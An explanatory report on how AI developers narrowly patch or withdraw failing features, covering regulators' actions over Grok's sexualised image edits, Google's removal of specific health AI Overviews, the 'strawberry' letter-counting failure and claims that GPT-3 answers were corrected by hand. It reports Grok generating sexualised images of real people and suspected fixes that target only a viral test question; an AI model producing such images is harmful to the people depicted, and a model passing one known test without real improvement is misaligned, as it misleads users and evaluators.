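The Act left a gap very similar to the one in X's own restrictions. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the law covers images users share with one another, so it could investigate what Grok posted on X. The law generally does not cover an image that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the same service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, but it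 was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how they developed and deployed Grok.

Ofcom also planned to audit Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This audit, too, covered Grok only on X.

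By October Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's page on the case, gives no results from the audit. It describes a different fault, which sometimes let users who had not proved they were adults see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then paused the child-protection part of the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

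The European Commission ordered X in early January to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the questions under investigation, including whether X reported on the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform. X had announced both rounds of restrictions before the investigation opened, but a Commission official told reporters that they had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

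The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about the case. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could leave Grok out only by treating it as a separate service. Vergnolle argues that this was wrong because Grok is either part of X or a system closely related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave the chatbots they offer users out of their risk assessments.

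Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling, supplying or using AI systems that make "nudified" images of people without their consent. The ban extends to apps that contain such a system, so it should apply whether users reach the tool through a social network or a separate app. But it may not cover all the images Grok produced in January. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes the ban as applying to sexually explicit images, and some of the pictures that Reuters obtained showed people in swimwear.

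On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) says the companies launched the image tool without proper safeguards. Dufresne also found the safeguards they had added since then insufficient, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed this, saying they had removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok.

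Dufresne recommended, among other things, that the companies suspend the tool until they had put all the appropriate safeguards in place. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes him as saying, "So press pause, fix the issue". The companies declined, and he has no power to make them comply.

### Switching a feature off or narrowing it

Dufresne was asking xAI to do roughly what Google had done in 2024. He argued that a pause would give the companies a reason to fix the problem quickly. Google's experience only partly supports this, since its pause lasted six months, although Pichai had spoken of weeks. But Gemini made no offensive pictures of people during the pause, while Grok continued to make sexualised images as xAI added restrictions.

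A complete pause is also much easier to check. Anyone could confirm Google's by asking Gemini for a picture of a person. To check xAI's restrictions, a tester had to try the X account and the separate app, with and without a subscription, in several countries, and repeat the tests whenever the company might have changed something. Other fixes that cover only part of a product are hard to check for the same reason. OpenAI's block on names worked in the ChatGPT app but not in the API, and Google left AI Mode available for medical questions after removing some of its AI Overviews.

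Narrowing a feature instead of withdrawing it preserves its harmless uses, which are the majority. Google's pause stopped everyone from making pictures of footballers because Gemini had drawn popes inaccurately, whereas Grok's subscribers could still edit their holiday photographs. But this argument is weaker for Grok because its failure was more serious. An inaccurate picture of a pope mainly embarrasses Google, while a sexualised photograph harms the person in it, even if they have never used Grok. A restriction that still lets two in three attempts succeed gives that person very little protection.

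xAI could also have chosen something between these two courses. It could have stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people everywhere, on X and in the separate app, while leaving pictures of landscapes and invented characters alone. Google drew a similar line when it brought people back to Gemini in August 2024 and barred photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. When Reuters tried the same or nearly the same requests on Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama in January 2026, all three declined to produce any images.

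## Answers removed search by search: Google's AI Overviews

Google can remove an AI Overview from a single search without turning the feature off elsewhere. It did this in May 2024, after an Overview listed glue as a pizza ingredient, and again in January 2026, after others gave misleading normal ranges for liver tests. Both times, Google also mentioned broader improvements. Outsiders can check a removal by repeating the search, but they have found the improvements much harder to check.

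### How Google produces an Overview

If Google's trigger rule allows an Overview for a search, the company's search system finds relevant pages, and a customised version of its Gemini model writes a summary of them with links. Google wrote in its post of 30 May 2024 that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, as other products built on language models might, because they show only information that top web results back up. It attributed most errors instead to the system misreading the search, misreading the language of a page, or finding little good material on the subject.

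An answer can therefore disappear because Google has changed which searches trigger an AI Overview, even if the model would still write the same bad summary of the same pages.

Outsiders cannot inspect the rule. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the Washington University study of 55,393 searches, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out that Google names the kinds of topic it avoids but publishes no criteria or thresholds. They found markedly fewer Overviews on politically sensitive subjects, so the rule seems to treat some subjects differently. They also found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so Google's "top web results" are not just the links a user sees below the summary.

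Google also changes which searches trigger an Overview for reasons unrelated to scandals. When Overviews launched in the United States, 9to5Google (2024) noticed that they appeared less often than during the previous year's trial, when almost any search had triggered one.

### Glue on pizza

Google began showing Overviews to American users on 14 May 2024, and reports of nonsensical answers followed within days. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), one Overview answered "how many rocks should I eat?" by suggesting one a day, and another gave a pizza recipe that included glue.

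Some of the stranger answers disappeared soon after users shared them, and people suspected that Google was removing them by hand. Google more or less confirmed this. Its spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth said the company was "taking swift action" to remove Overviews on certain searches "where appropriate under our content policies", according to Business Insider, which cited The Verge.

In the post of 30 May, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, emphasized broader changes instead. She wrote, "We don't simply 'fix' queries one by one", and said that Google works on updates that help many searches at once, including ones it hasn't seen yet. This is compatible with Farnsworth's statement, because the word "simply" allows for individual fixes as well, and the same post mentions established processes for removing individual responses that break Google's policies.

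Besides the limits on satire and forum posts as sources, the changes Google listed mostly concerned the rule for when an Overview appears. Google improved its detection of nonsensical searches that should not get an Overview, restricted Overviews on searches where they "were not proving to be as helpful", and refined the rule further for health searches. The post was vague about how Google handled the model's misreading of sources. Google said that Overviews had misinterpreted a page in a small number of cases, and that it had either improved its algorithms or removed the response, but it did not say how often it had done each.

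The emphasis on triggers and sources fits Google's diagnosis of the rocks answer. Before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had searched for that question or written about it seriously. One of the few pages about it was a satirical article republished by a geological software company, which the Overview summarised accurately. Blocking the phrase "how many rocks should I eat" would have been a narrow fix, whereas keeping satire out of the sources should also prevent mistakes on other subjects, provided that Google's systems can detect satire republished on sites like this company's.

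There is very little evidence on whether these changes worked. Nearly two weeks after the post, a photo caption in Fortune's article on pranks against search engines still described glue on pizza as "one persistent recommendation" from AI Overviews (Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). The caption doesn't include who searched, what they searched for or when, so it is only a hint that the problem outlasted the repair. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test that repeated the May searches and then tried other jokes from satirical sites and forums.

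Fake screenshots make the episode even harder to reconstruct. Google said that a very large number were circulating, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and that those Overviews had never appeared. It encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. That was reasonable advice for spotting a fake, but it works badly once a company has begun removing real answers, because a missing Overview could mean either that Google removed the answer or that somebody invented it.

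Google also reported finding content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million of the different searches that produced Overviews. This figure doesn't measure how often Overviews were wrong, because the policies cover problems such as harmful and obscene material, and an Overview can give a wrong date without violating them.

### The liver test searches

The British Liver Trust, a charity, noticed in early 2025 that Google was giving misleading answers to people who asked for the normal range of liver blood tests. In May, 70 health organisations contributed to a report on Google's AI results. The report became public only in January 2026 (British Liver Trust (2026)).

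The Guardian had already published its first article on the subject on 2 January 2026, the date given in the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*. The newspaper had run a range of health searches and shown the Overviews to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's summary of the investigation, *The Guardian*, includes several of their assessments. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Another Overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

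Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It said the vast majority of Overviews were factual and helpful.

On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Overviews no longer appeared for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". They still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" ("lft" stands for liver function test). The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* adds that Google said it was reviewing these new examples. Storyboard18 found that several hours after the Guardian's report, none of the variants tried produced an Overview, though AI Mode was still offered.

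Android Authority wrote on the Monday that a slightly different wording still brought up a summary, but it cited the Guardian, so it was probably repeating Sunday's result. On the Tuesday morning, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found no Overview for either original search, only short excerpts from ordinary results. The coverage names no removals other than the two liver searches and their variants, and doesn't mention whether Google also acted on the advice about pancreatic cancer or the pap test.

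Google defended the answers in a statement to the press. It said a team of its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The company said that when Overviews miss some context, it works "to make broad improvements" and acts under its policies where appropriate.

Vanessa Hebditch, the British Liver Trust's director of communications and policy, was pleased that the two Overviews had gone. But she objected that Google had dealt with particular searches, while a person who worded the question differently could still get a misleading answer, and other AI-generated health information could be just as confusing. She said that a liver function test is a collection of blood tests, and that interpreting it takes much more than comparing numbers with a list. She added that the Overviews set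 out the tests in bold, so readers could easily miss that the ranges might not apply to their own test, and did not warn that a person with serious liver disease can have normal results.

Hebditch and Google's clinicians may both have been right. Every number in such a summary can match those on a good website, and the summary can still falsely reassure a patient by leaving out the warning they most need.

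### Why the rewordings stopped working

Google may have extended its block to the "lft" searches after the Guardian published them, or it may already have been making a wider change to searches about liver tests, which reached those wordings a few hours later.

An extension seems more likely than a wider change, though the evidence is thin. The variants lost their Overviews on the day a national newspaper printed them, just after Google had said it was reviewing those examples. The case for a wider change rests mainly on Google's remark about broad improvements, which describes how the company works in general, not what it did to liver searches that weekend.

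Some of the difference could also be chance. The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, according to Search Engine Journal. Whether an Overview appears at all also seems to vary, since a team testing Overviews for the New York Times repeated a search several times when none appeared at first. Location may matter too, as Xu and colleagues warn about their own results, all collected from one place in the United States. Still, chance is a weaker explanation for several missing summaries than for one, and none of the variants tried that Sunday produced an Overview.

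A tester could have told these explanations apart that week by searching for phrases no newspaper had printed, such as "normal range for bilirubin", which liver function tests measure. If those searches still produced Overviews, Google had probably blocked only the published phrases. Searches about kidney or thyroid tests would have shown whether the change went beyond the liver. Nobody seems to have published such a check, and Gizmodo's check that Tuesday covered only the two original searches.

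On 29 January the British Liver Trust announced that Google had "adjusted" its summaries about liver blood tests, and its chief executive, Pamela Healy, welcomed "improvements" in them. The Trust was probably referring to the same removals, rather than to new Overviews that included the missing context. It does not quote or describe a new summary, and Healy's statement is nearly identical to the one Hebditch had given the Guardian, except that it mentions "improvements" instead of the removal. Healy also repeated the warning that a differently worded search might still bring up a misleading answer.

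### How accurate health Overviews are

A few bad examples cannot establish how often Overviews go wrong, and the best measurement of this for health questions came after the liver removals. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, using American English settings. The questions came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic conversations about health. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

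Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then graded the Overviews against more than 41,000 of the physicians' criteria. To check whether these grades were reliable, the team compared the model's grades with those of physicians on 3,000 examples. The model agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

The Overviews earned 38.2% of all available points. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and only 21.6% of those for completeness. Answers lost accuracy points for leaving out information they should have included as well as for stating errors, so the 54.2% score does not mean that nearly half of the statements were false. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for the other 11%. The liver summaries, which left out warnings, were thus a fairly typical failure.

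For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians' list named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews made at least one such claim. A more general check for factual errors had a 93.4% pass rate, but 28% of the Overviews that passed it contained an error the physicians had named. Overviews did best on emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for it.

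These scores probably make Overviews look somewhat worse than they are on everyday searches. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words, three times that of the Guardian's liver searches. OpenAI also designed the test for chatbots, which tend to write longer answers. Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer, but 44 words is still long for a Google search.

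An older study by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used questions closer to what people type. It took 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy from a public record of real Bing searches, and people assessed the results. Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches and were nearly always relevant, but only 11% contained a medical safeguard.

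Hu and colleagues also compared Overviews with featured snippets, the passages that Google takes from a single web page and shows near the top of the results. Where both appeared for the same search, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Snippets carried safeguards even less often than Overviews did, in 7% of cases. Google defended Overviews in both May 2024 and January 2026 by saying that they were about as accurate as featured snippets. Even if that is true, the defence is weakened by how often the two disagree when a user sees both.

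None of these researchers asked the same health questions before and after January 2026, so their results cannot show whether Google's "broad improvements" had any effect. They do show that missing context was still widespread eight months after Google removed the liver summaries.

### Whether better sources would help

In 2024 Google tried to improve Overviews partly by changing which pages the model summarised. That approach assumes that the answer depends closely on the pages, which Agnoli and colleagues found reasons to doubt. They used a program called HallOumi to judge whether the cited pages supported each statement. After correcting for the program's mistakes, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

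Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well against the physicians' criteria as those with sources. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it retrieves, or may write an answer and then look for pages that match it. They could not determine which without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieved pages. If either explanation is right, removing poor pages would correct answers like the one about rocks, which came straight from a page, but would do little to improve most health answers.

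Estimates of how well the sources support Overviews vary widely with the method. Xu and colleagues found only 11% of claims unsupported. The cited pages contradicted about four in ten of these and did not address the others. Xu's team used a different AI model as the judge and trending searches, which Agnoli and colleagues consider much simpler than their own. Both teams found that the credibility of a source had little to do with whether the Overview reported it correctly.

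Only one of these tests measured Overviews more than once, and it covered general knowledge. The New York Times commissioned it from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Overviews answered 85% of questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

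Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This does not address the complaint about what people search for. The test also counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it got other facts wrong. In one example from the Times, Google gave the correct age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

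The gain in accuracy came with a new model, so it probably extends to many questions that nobody had complained about. On the 158 questions for which Oumi could compare both versions, the share of Overviews with the right answer rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions. But the answers also became harder to check, as the share that gave the right answer but also contained a claim the cited sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%.

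## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Letter counting is easier to check than health advice because the right answer is never in dispute and anyone can try a new word. Researchers have also studied why language models miscount letters, so outsiders can ask whether a fix for "strawberry" addressed the cause or only that word.

### Why models miscount letters

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often several letters long, and gives a language model a number for each token instead of the letters. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned in training that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add these up. If it had learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two, it would reach a total of two, the wrong answer that made the question famous.

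The split also depends on how the user writes the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" and shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits each one. A space before the word, a capital letter or a bracket changes the tokens, and in capitals even "berry" splits into "B" and "ERRY". The 16 versions use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn that all these sequences spell the same word.

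The space matters most in practice because a word in a sentence usually follows one. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an online essay, gives the numbers that GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" The word "strawberry" and the space before it form a single token, number 101830. With this wording, GPT-4o receives no separate token for "berry" and needs to have learned the spelling of the whole token. The common explanation that the double r is hidden inside "berry" therefore doesn't apply here.

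Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, provide good evidence that tokenization affects how well models count letters. They asked eight openly available models for the length of English words and of random strings with the same range of lengths. The models generally did better on the random strings, even though they had never seen them before. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English, so less of the spelling is hidden inside each token. Across all the tasks in the study, results for English and random text differed by a statistically significant amount in 25 comparisons, and random text was easier in 23 of them.

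Accuracy also fell as English words took up more tokens. When the models answered without reasoning first, they gave the right length for 97.7% of words with one token, but for 46.2% of words with six or more. Some of this drop may be due to length, because words with more tokens tend to have more letters.

Tokens are probably not the whole explanation, though. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) altered words to expose more of their letters, for example by inserting or swapping characters, but no alteration helped every model tested. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that errors did not depend on how common a word or its tokens were. Models made more errors on longer words and especially on words with repeated letters. "Strawberry" and "cranberry" are both such words, with three r's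 each.

### Where the count gets lost

A model may also have the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the letter count inside 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 2 to 9 billion weights. They first gave the models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

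A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the letter count from the numbers the model had computed for the word's last token. At most layers, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time on words it had not seen, even for words whose letters the model itself then miscounted.

The team traced this information through two of the smaller models. In a Qwen model, the count became harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then shifted probability away from the right number and towards the model's usual answer. The final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30% in the Qwen model and 7% in a Llama model. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

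This conclusion is plausible but not certain. A classifier trained to find the count can pick up information that the model cannot use, so its success does not prove that the model has counted. The models were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and they had to answer in one step, without writing out the letters first. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights failed in the same way as those with 2 or 3 billion.

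If the same thing happens in larger models, teaching a model to spell will not be enough to make it count.

### From the 2024 meme to "at long last"

The mistake became a popular joke in August 2024, when the press was also reporting on an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected examples. In one, from the magazine Inc, a user spelled out the word to show that it had three r's. ChatGPT replied that this was "a fun twist" but that there were still only two. A reader of the blog found that the chatbot got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right.

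By 5 December, GPT-4o seemed able to count the letters in "strawberry". In Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman showed it answering correctly, and he thought OpenAI had fixed letter counting for single words in general. But when he asked for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT went through it word by word, skipped some words, miscounted others and gave a total of 56. The right answer is 50, and ChatGPT's counts for the individual words added up to 55.

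Liberman's readers soon found exceptions among single words too. One reader got the right answer to "How many instances of the letter R are there in the word "strawberry"?", but got "two" for the shorter "How many Rs are in strawberry?" The word follows a quotation mark in the longer question and a space in the shorter one, so GPT-4o may have received different tokens. The difference could also have been chance, since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

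Another reader reported that ChatGPT correctly counted three r's in "elderberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. The "cranberry" mistake was public more than sixteen months before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry".

The original mistake also came back, or had never fully gone away. In December 2025, *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ChatGPT, running OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.2, found two r's in both "strawberry" and "raspberry". Six other chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, answered three for "strawberry". A month earlier, Rabe and colleagues had found that the most advanced models answered correctly when asked directly. GPT-5.2 may have been worse at this than its predecessor, or the two tests may have used different wordings or settings. Gülen does not say how often he asked or whether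 ChatGPT reasoned before answering.

Gülen blames the tokenizer, which split the word into "st", "raw" and "berry" in his test, and says the other chatbots did better because they used different tokenizers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his result for Microsoft's Copilot, which answered correctly and which he says can run on OpenAI's technology. If Copilot was using the same OpenAI model, it presumably received the same tokens. Its instructions, its tools or chance could explain the different answer.

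This was the background to OpenAI's "at long last" post of 28 April 2026, which also claimed success on a riddle about driving to a car wash. In the tests that followed, ChatGPT found only one or two r's in "cranberry". When TechRadar's reporter questioned the answer, ChatGPT admitted the mistake and blamed a "counting error". This explanation is no better evidence of the cause than the one it gave for failing to write "David Mayer".

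Neither TechRadar nor 9to5Google reports a response from OpenAI to the suspicion that it had hard-coded the answer. One of Liberman's readers had already guessed in December 2024 that OpenAI did this for "strawberry" because the question was causing so much bad publicity. Liberman pointed out that ChatGPT also seemed to get other words right. When he learned that a shorter wording still produced "two", he added that any hard-coding must be "kind of fragile".

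Hard-coding, training on the viral prompt, or an improvement in counting too small to work reliably on "cranberry" would explain the April 2026 results equally well. Neither outlet reports asking about another letter in "strawberry" or using a misspelling such as "strawbery", which has only two r's. If ChatGPT had repeatedly answered "three" for "strawbery", the suspicion that it was repeating a stored or memorised answer would have been much stronger.

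### Whether models learned the viral question

Rabe and colleagues argue that the "strawberry" question "has been explicitly trained into recent models". As evidence, they present screenshots from 16 November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Google's Gemini make mistakes on variations of the question, including misspelled words and a made-up word. An extra r in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis were enough to make Gemini fail. They also present screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence for the claim.

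"Strawberry" spelled with an extra r is a reversed variant, because it has four r's and "three" becomes wrong. A chatbot that still answers "three" may be repeating a learned answer, or it may have taken the extra r for a typo and answered about "strawberry", as chatbots usually do with misspellings.

Failure on a made-up word is even weaker evidence of a narrow fix. A model learns how common words are spelled from its training data, which cannot contain the spelling of a newly invented word. It would therefore probably do better on "strawberry" than on an invented word even if no developer had trained it on the viral prompt.

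The screenshots also cannot show how often the models failed. Each records one answer, and the same chatbot might have answered correctly on another try. Rabe and colleagues say that the November examples were easy to find and are a selection from "a few attempts made to trip up the models", but they do not report how many attempts succeeded. Their paper is mainly about a new way of building models and uses the screenshots as illustrations rather than as a test.

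A fairer comparison would use real words that resemble "strawberry" in length and number of repeated letters. The "cranberry" results of April 2026 come closest, and they suggest that ChatGPT did better on "strawberry" than on a very similar word. But they consist of a few answers from a few people.

Even a large, consistent gap would not prove that OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT on the question. After almost two years of jokes, many web pages stated that "strawberry" has three r's, and a model could learn this from ordinary training data, which is a form of contamination. Claude 4 could have learned the correct answer it gave Breunig in the same way.

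### Anthropic's counting instructions

Anthropic's earlier repair is much better documented, because the company published it. Anthropic's system prompt for text chats with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9 September 2024 does not mention counting. A later prompt, for the model version dated 22 October 2024, says that Claude can count letters accurately only if it writes a number after each one. It instructs Claude to do this for small counts and, for a long text, to tell the user that it can give only an approximate figure unless it copies out every item.

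For Claude 3.7, Anthropic turned this description into a stricter rule. In the wording Willison quotes, Claude "only answers the person once it has performed this explicit counting step". The first version appeared within months of the "strawberry" joke, which suggests a connection, but the prompts include no reason for the instruction.

The instruction addresses the cause of the error. If Claude writes "s, t, r" with a number after each letter, each letter will usually be its own token, so the model no longer has to work out which letters a larger token contains. Nobody seems to have published a test of Claude's counting with and without the instruction.

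### Fixes aimed at the cause

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, without being told to. This helps with counting for the same reason, but only if the model spells the word correctly. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about how many letters "strawberry" has. The model starts with eight, then spells the word as "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and gets nine. It then spells the word correctly and gets ten, but continues to treat that result as doubtful because it differs from the initial figure of eight.

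Larni and colleagues found that, for English words with six or more tokens, models that reasoned first gave the right length 75% of the time, compared with 46.2% for models that did not. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different models and the smallest ones appeared only in the group without reasoning. Reasoning also does not always help. Qwen3.6-27B, which the team tested both ways, was better at recognising palindromes without reasoning (95.2%) than with it (88.6%).

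Running a program is more reliable. When Liberman asked ChatGPT a second time how many e's were in his sentence, it wrote a few lines of code that counted them and returned 50. The result is right as long as the model copies the text into the program correctly.

The remaining difficulty is getting the model to use the program. ChatGPT could already run code in December 2024, yet it first tried to count the e's itself and got them wrong. Liberman was puzzled that OpenAI did not direct the system to a method it could evidently use. One of his readers replied that a model needs dedicated training to recognise when to use a tool, and that counting letters was probably a low priority. This seems a reasonable explanation for why the failure lasted so long, since very few people need to count the letters in a word.

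OpenAI could also train a model on counting questions, though the improvement might not extend to words outside the training examples. Datta and colleagues did not try this. They did test versions of their models that the developers had further trained to follow instructions, and these still scored only around 40%. Such general training evidently does not teach small models to count, but this result is little evidence about whether training on counting itself would work.

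Rabe and colleagues tried to give the model each token's spelling directly. A model normally represents a token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training and that contains no explicit record of the letters. Their method adds a second list that represents the spelling. The model learns a separate embedding for every possible byte, the unit in which computers store text (an English letter takes up one byte). The method takes the embeddings for the token's first 16 bytes, adjusts each to mark the byte's position, and adds them together. It then scales the sum to about the same size as the ordinary embedding and averages the two. The model still processes the same tokens, so the computation needed to run it hardly changes.

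The team trained models with and without this addition on the same data, then tested the largest pair, which had about 918 million weights each, on words of 4 to 10 letters. With the addition, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a given letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could spell any word backwards, and both usually wrote the word forwards instead.

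The improved model still got nearly three in four counting questions wrong. But when Rabe and colleagues asked it the famous "strawberry" question, it answered "3", while the ordinary model answered "2". Anyone who tried only that question would have concluded that the improved model could count.

These results are compatible with those of Datta and colleagues. The models that Rabe and colleagues trained were less than half the size of the smallest ones Datta's team studied, so they may have lacked the spelling information that the larger ones had but did not use. In that case, better embeddings might help a large model less, and Rabe and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits could disappear in larger models. They have not tried adding the method to an already trained model, so for now a company would have to train a new model from scratch to use it.

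### Other words in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a systematic letter-counting test of the strongest models available in late 2026. The most recent reports about ChatGPT are the "cranberry" answers from April and the viral video from September in which it miscounted the e's in a word. They show that it could still fail, but not how often.

The tests Larni and colleagues published in October 2026 are the best recent substitute. The largest of their eight models had only 32 billion weights, and the team asked how long a word was or whether it contained a certain letter, not how many times the letter appeared. Bigger models did better. After seeing four worked examples, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights gave the right length 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Several of the models were almost always right about whether a word contained a letter.

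The strongest models probably do no worse than this on ordinary words, at least when they reason before answering. But finding a word's length is easier than counting the r's in "cranberry", because the model doesn't have to tell one letter from another, and a chatbot may answer a short question without reasoning. TechRadar's test used GPT-5.5, a leading model at the time.

Longer texts remain much harder. Larni and colleagues also gave the models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the passage between two character positions, such as the 300th and the 320th. The best model returned exactly the right passage 6.75% of the time.

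## Riddles and the car wash question

ChatGPT can count letters reliably by running a program, but no simple program can solve a riddle or work out whether someone needs their car. The model has to produce the answer itself, and it may be right only because the question was in its training data or because the way it usually responds happens to give the correct answer.

### Did people correct GPT-3's answers by hand?

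Months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, people already suspected it of patching individual answers. In January 2022 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, published some of the sillier answers from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers contradicted one another, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he tried again on 18 March, he got two answers advising against it in identical words.

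Smith also made up new questions. His Mind Matters article *The AI Illusion* (2022) lists seven that GPT-3 answered badly or evasively on 18 March and sensibly on 19 March. On the first day, it answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because boxes are larger. On the second day, it gave the reason that a box doesn't move. It first replied that there was no definitive answer to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat, but a day later it recommended the match. When Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, its answer was evasive again.

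OpenAI said in its description of the model that about 40 contractors had labelled training data. Smith concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's bad answers overnight, which would mean OpenAI was quietly making narrow fixes every day. He took the evasive reply to the reworded question as confirmation.

The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim on his blog, in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), and later added a correction. An OpenAI spokesperson had told a reporter, Katyanna Quach, that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Quach explained that the contractors had produced data that OpenAI then used to train GPT-3, and she did not think they were editing its answers on an ongoing basis. Gelman called his post misleading and changed its title. He also reported that Smith now thought he had been mistaken.

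Some of the changes Smith saw were probably due to chance. GPT-3 chose each token partly at random, so the same question could get different answers. One of Gelman's readers asked the campfire question several times and got both "A match." and "You can start a campfire with either a match or a bat." Smith also retested questions that GPT-3 had just failed, so any change in the quality of its answers was likely to look like an improvement.

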